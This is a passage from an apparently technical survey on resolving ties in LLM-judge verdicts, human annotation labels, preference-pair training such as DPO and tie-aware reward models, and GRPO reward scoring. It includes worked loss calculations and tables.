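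Wang and colleagues tested whether their methods make a judge's comparisons more consistent. They counted contradictions among sets of answers, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They also counted cases where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge, the methods reduced the share of sets with a contradiction from 15.22% to 4.40%. Exact agreement with the correct comparisons rose by 1.19 to 6.85 percentage points across judges of different sizes.

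Part of the improvement in consistency probably comes from having fewer ties, because most of the observed contradictions involved ties. Some of these contradictions may not be mistakes. If A is slightly better than B and B slightly better than C, a judge could reasonably miss both small differences but notice the larger one between A and C.

A later test in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* gives more direct evidence about accuracy. On 120 new items at temperature 1, adding up probabilities over four calls raised Qwen's accuracy from 67.5% for a single call to 82.6%, and Gemma's from 78.8% to 82.3%. Single verdicts differed between the two orders 42% of the time for Qwen and 17% for Gemma. Aggregated results could not differ this way because each included both orders, but the wording of the prompt still changed them in 2.6% of prompt comparisons for Qwen and 4.3% for Gemma.

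The researchers also tried PGED, which adds up both judges' votes and uses eight calls per verdict. The tie rule still affected its accuracy, which was 83.5% when the remaining ties counted as abstentions and 86.3% when a coin flip settled them.

Probabilities are most useful when the verdict is the first piece of text the judge produces, as it was in at least 99.7% of the calls in that test. When a judge reasons at length first, the reasoning usually settles the verdict before the judge states it, so the verdict's probability is close to 100% whichever answer the judge chooses. Dadkhahi and colleagues found that weighting such verdicts by probability added little, so their method counts repeated votes instead.

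## Ties in human annotation and training labels

Developers also train models on combined labels. A bad tie-break in an evaluation changes one item's score, but one in the training data affects how the model treats similar items. Most training files hold one label per item, so a label from a two–two split looks as certain as one that all four annotators chose.

Suppose two of four annotators label a comment hateful. A developer training a hate-speech filter can give the comment a default label, pick a label at random, delete the comment, or ask an expert to adjudicate. The developer can also use a soft label, a target between 0 and 1 equal to the share of annotators who chose "hateful", which is 0.5 here.

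The filter outputs a probability q that the comment is hateful. Training usually minimizes the binary cross-entropy,

loss = −[t log q + (1 − t) log(1 − q)],

where t is the target. Each training step moves the filter's raw score for the comment in proportion to t − q. The last column of the table gives this push when the filter currently predicts 90%.

| Treatment | Target t | Loss is lowest at | Push at q = 0.9 |
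|---|---|---|---|
| Default label "hateful" | 1 | q = 1 | +0.1 |
| Default label "not hateful" | 0 | q = 0 | −0.9 |
| Random label | 1 or 0 | q = 1 or q = 0 | +0.1 or −0.9 |
| Deletion | none | no particular q | none |
| Adjudication | the expert's label | q = 1 or q = 0 | +0.1 or −0.9 |
| Soft label | 0.5 | q = 0.5 | −0.4 |

With a soft label of 0.5, the loss cannot fall below log 2, or about 0.69. A high training loss on tied items therefore does not mean that the filter has failed to learn them.

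A random label gives the same push as the soft label on average, since +0.1 and −0.9 average to −0.4. If a thousand similar comments tie and each gets its own random label, the filter should end up near 50% on them. But developers normally draw each label only once, and a large model that sees the same data several times can memorize those labels.

Giving every tied item the same default label shifts a model's predictions toward that label. Suppose the filter cannot distinguish between the comments in a group, and the majority vote was hateful for 60% of them, harmless for 20%, and tied for the other 20%. The filter will learn to predict an 80% probability that each comment is hateful if ties count as hateful, and 60% if they count as harmless. Random or soft labels for the ties give 70%, and deleting the ties gives 75%.

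### How dataset builders resolve ties

*CODA-19* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) is an early example of breaking ties by a fixed order of labels. Its 248 online workers labeled 168,286 fragments of research abstracts as Background, Purpose, Method, Finding or Other. Nine workers labeled each abstract, but their votes on a fragment could still tie 4–4–1 or 3–3–3. The winner was then whichever tied label came first in the order Finding, Method, Purpose, Background, Other.

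"Other" therefore lost every tie, although workers were instructed to use it when they were unsure. If four workers chose "Finding" and four chose "Other", a model would be trained on the label "Finding" with no indication of the tie. The tie-breaking order probably did little harm overall, since the final labels matched a biomedical expert's on 82.2% of fragments, close to the 85.0% on which two experts matched each other.

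AfriHate, a collection of hate-speech data in 15 African languages, resolves some ties in favor of the worst label. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators chose among "abuse", "hate" and "neutral", and that in five languages "hate" took priority when four annotators split two to two. This rule does not settle a tie between "abuse" and "neutral". The rule may have decided many labels in Somali, where all the annotators agreed on only 35.5% of items.

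Many dataset papers do not explain how they resolve disagreements between annotators. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Among those that had to combine several labels into one, 34% used majority voting and 14% had someone decide each item by hand. Only 8% reported bringing in extra workers or experts to break ties, and 46% did not clearly report any method.

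The term "majority" is ambiguous. In the instructions for classifying these papers, Klie and colleagues define majority voting as choosing the label "assigned by at least half of the annotators", so both labels qualify in a two–two split. Elsewhere they define it as choosing the most common label, and they use "supermajority" for a rule that requires more than half. If a dataset paper mentions only a "majority vote", the term could refer to any of these rules.

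### Mistakes and lasting disagreement

The right way to handle a tie depends on why the annotators split. Belay and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement: poor instructions or careless work, ambiguous text, and differences in annotators' backgrounds and views.

If a tie occurred because someone clicked the wrong button, the item has a right answer, which the developer can find by asking an expert or collecting more votes. If each annotator is right 90% of the time, there is a 93% chance that at least eight of ten new annotators will agree. If the public is evenly divided on whether a comment is hateful, the chance is only 11%. Collecting ten new votes on a sample of tied items is therefore a good way to find out whether a dataset's ties come from mistakes or disagreement.

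Adding a fifth annotator to break a two–two tie works when the tie comes from a mistake, but not when it reflects lasting disagreement. If half of all readers object to a comment, the fifth vote shows only which half the new annotator belongs to, so the three–two majority is effectively random. Soft labels, which record the share of votes for each answer, preserve the disagreement, as does training on each group's labels separately.

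Soft labels can mislead when disagreement comes from mistakes. Suppose three of four annotators, each right 90% of the time, call a comment hateful. If both labels are equally common and the annotators err independently, the comment is 98.8% likely to be hateful, but a soft label based on the vote share would be 75%. When the votes split evenly, both figures are 50%. A soft label is therefore reasonable for a tie even when the developer does not know its cause, though an expert's answer is better if the tie came from a mistake.

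Deletion makes most sense for items that nobody could label properly, such as garbled text. Klie and colleagues advise finding out why annotators disagreed before removing anything, because filtering can make a dataset less diverse. They prefer to improve the instructions so that disputed items have an answer.

Belay and colleagues try to preserve different views by grouping annotators who tend to agree into clusters. Each cluster produces its own label for an item. If a cluster ties, a third or fifth annotator breaks the tie on tasks that allow one label, and the cluster keeps all the labels on tasks that allow several. A model then learns to predict each cluster's label, and a majority vote of those predictions gives the final answer.

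The researchers prefer an odd number of clusters because it "eliminates the possibility of ties". But their sentiment task has three labels, so three clusters can still tie if each has a different label.

The researchers tested the approach on 40 datasets in 18 languages. On hate speech, a model with a separate output for each cluster averaged 73.9 on macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives every label equal weight. A model trained on majority labels averaged 61.2. Part of that gap comes from isiZulu, where the models scored 89.7 and 21.0, which suggests the majority-label model's training went wrong. Without isiZulu, the gap shrinks from 12.7 points to 8.0. They also scored every model against majority labels, so the test does not show whether the clusters represent minority views better.

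### Preference pairs without a winner

Much of the feedback that shapes chat models comes from annotators or AI judges who pick the better of two responses. A reward model learns to score responses from these choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model itself. It treats

β log(π / π_ref)

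as a response's reward, where π is the probability that the model now gives the response, π_ref is its probability under the original model, and β controls how far the two may drift apart. If d is the winner's reward minus the loser's, the loss is −log σ(d), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

This is the cross-entropy from above with a target of 1. The loss keeps falling as d grows, so arbitrarily picking a winner in a tied pair trains the model to prefer that response ever more strongly. Developers often avoid this by discarding close pairs, as Meta did when it trained Llama 3.

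In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training on tied pairs. They had a translation model produce 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. When they added the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, labelling the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, translation quality fell.

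Leaving the ties out caused a different problem. On new tied pairs, the model trained only on clear ones had an average reward difference near zero but a standard deviation of 13.2, so it often gave very different rewards to translations of almost equal quality. A classifier based on its rewards correctly identified 87% of clear pairs but only 33% of tied ones.

### Dropping ties and flipping coins

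Dropping ties can also exaggerate how much better one response is than another, while coin flips make the difference look smaller. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove the second point for annotators who have to pick a winner and choose at random when they see no difference. With enough data, a standard reward model learns that A beats B with probability

P(A wins) + ½ P(tie).

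The size of the error depends on how ties arise. In a model that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, people report a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. In Davidson's model, ties leave the odds of A against B unchanged. Suppose A's true reward is 1 point higher than B's and equally good responses tie half the time. Under Rao and Kupper's model, A wins 47.5% of comparisons, loses 10.9% and ties 41.5%. The table shows the reward difference that a standard reward model would learn.

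| Treatment of ties | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Include them in the model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Drop them | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Flip a coin for each | 0.77 | 0.50 |

All three treatments rank the responses correctly. But an exaggerated difference can lead a model to change too much for a small improvement, and a shrunken one can lead it to change too little for a large one. Liu and colleagues show that the shrinkage under Rao and Kupper's model has an upper limit, which is 0.51 points with this setting.

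Their proof depends on annotators choosing at random. If people who see no difference in quality tend to pick the longer response, a forced choice teaches the model to write longer responses.

### Objectives that include ties

A tie-aware objective avoids arbitrary winners by adding a separate loss for tied pairs, −log P(tie), which is lowest when the two responses have equal rewards. In DPO, equal rewards mean that the ratio between the two responses' probabilities is the same as in the original model, so the trained model may still produce one response more often than the other.

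Chen and colleagues built versions of DPO on the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models. Trained with tied pairs included, these versions matched the quality of ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs and stayed closer to the original model. With the Rao–Kupper version, the standard deviation of reward differences on tied pairs fell from 13.2 to 1.3. The classifier recognized 72% of tied pairs, but the share of clear pairs it recognized fell from 87% to 75%.

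Developers of image and video models use similar methods. *Reward Lightning* (2026) describes a video reward model trained with an objective like Rao and Kupper's, to keep it from assigning large reward differences to tied videos. For *EditReward* (2025), the researchers looked for tied pairs that involve a trade-off, such as when one edited image follows the instructions better and the other looks better. They turned each such pair into two training examples with opposite winners. If the reward model gives each image a single score, the average loss for the two examples equals the loss for a soft label of 0.5.

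Including ties does not always help. *RENEW* (2026) compares deleting ties with giving them a soft label of 0.5, for models that learn to predict what happens next in a maze, a sliding puzzle and the box-pushing game Sokoban. An automatic judge preferred whichever prediction was closer to the truth and declared a tie when the errors were equal. Over five runs per setting, neither treatment was consistently better, and most differences were within the margin of error. In Sokoban, including ties cut the error of a baseline method from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised the error of the main method from 0.078 to 0.085.

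### Using ties to remove shortcuts

Ties may be most valuable when a model has learned a shortcut, such as favoring long answers because the better answers in its training data were often longer. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) shows that models learn such shortcuts from standard preference training and proposes adding ties as a remedy. Each tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in the misleading feature, with the winner chosen at random.

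A follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, asks which ties help most. If m is the difference between the model's rewards for the two responses, the loss averaged over both possible winners is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is again the cross-entropy with a soft label of 0.5. Its push on the model is proportional to tanh(m/2). The push is zero if the model is already indifferent, and it grows as the model's mistaken preference gets stronger. The researchers therefore select the ties with the largest reward differences.

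In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to recommend hotels. Price, distance, star rating and some random noise determined which hotel was better. Seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, pointed to the better hotel in training but to the worse one in the test. The model picked the better hotel 74.6% of the time with 500 randomly chosen ties, and 92.1% of the time with the 500 ties that had the largest reward differences. Using 300 ties chosen this way worked better than using 750 random ones.

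These results are consistent with the drop in quality that Chen and colleagues found when they added tied pairs to ordinary DPO. Their test did not reverse any misleading pattern, so there was less to gain from restraining the model, and their winners were not random. The hotel ties were also equal by construction. When annotators split two to two, the responses may differ in qualities that people weigh differently, and treating them as equal may remove a preference worth learning. *SoliReward* (2025) similarly warns that wrongly labeling pairs as ties makes a reward model worse at telling good outputs from bad ones.

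### Zero reward and no training signal

AI judges also supply rewards during reinforcement learning, where a tie rule can immediately affect the model being trained. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on medical and scientific questions. A judge marked each criterion for a good answer "True" or "False", and the reward was the weighted share of criteria marked "True", so any other verdict added nothing.

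They used one judge per criterion, so no votes could tie. But if a developer replaced the judge with a panel of four and recorded "no verdict" when the votes tied two to two, the same formula would count that missing verdict as a zero.

Scoring a tie as zero can count against a response in training. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each question. In its standard form, each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If a panel passes seven of eight responses on a single criterion and ties on the eighth, a zero for the tie gives the eighth response a negative advantage.

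| Treatment of the tied response | Its advantage | Advantage of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| Reward of 0.5 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| Reward of 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left out of the group | none | 0 |

A reward of zero penalizes the tied response as strongly as if all four judges had failed it. Half credit does not reduce the penalty, because dividing by the standard deviation scales the smaller reward gap up to the same size. In versions of GRPO that skip this division, half credit would halve the penalty. Only a full pass or leaving the response out avoids the penalty.

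If the panel fails the other seven responses, scoring the tied response as zero makes all eight rewards equal, so the group gives no training signal. Half credit gives the tied response an advantage of +2.65, the same as a clear pass would get.

Equal rewards are common when verdicts are only "True" or "False". Zhang and colleagues compared these verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the share of response pairs with equal rewards in all eight settings, and the share of groups without a training signal in seven. Models trained with ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, but most gains were small. The benefit probably came from having fewer equal rewards, since the ratings were not more accurate. GPT-OSS-20B matched the reference labels less often with ratings than with "True" and "False" in all four of its settings.

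Scores can tie even on a finer scale. The reward model in *IRPM* (2026) gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of comparisons on average. Sampling eight scores for each response and comparing the averages removed many of these ties but required eight times as many calls.
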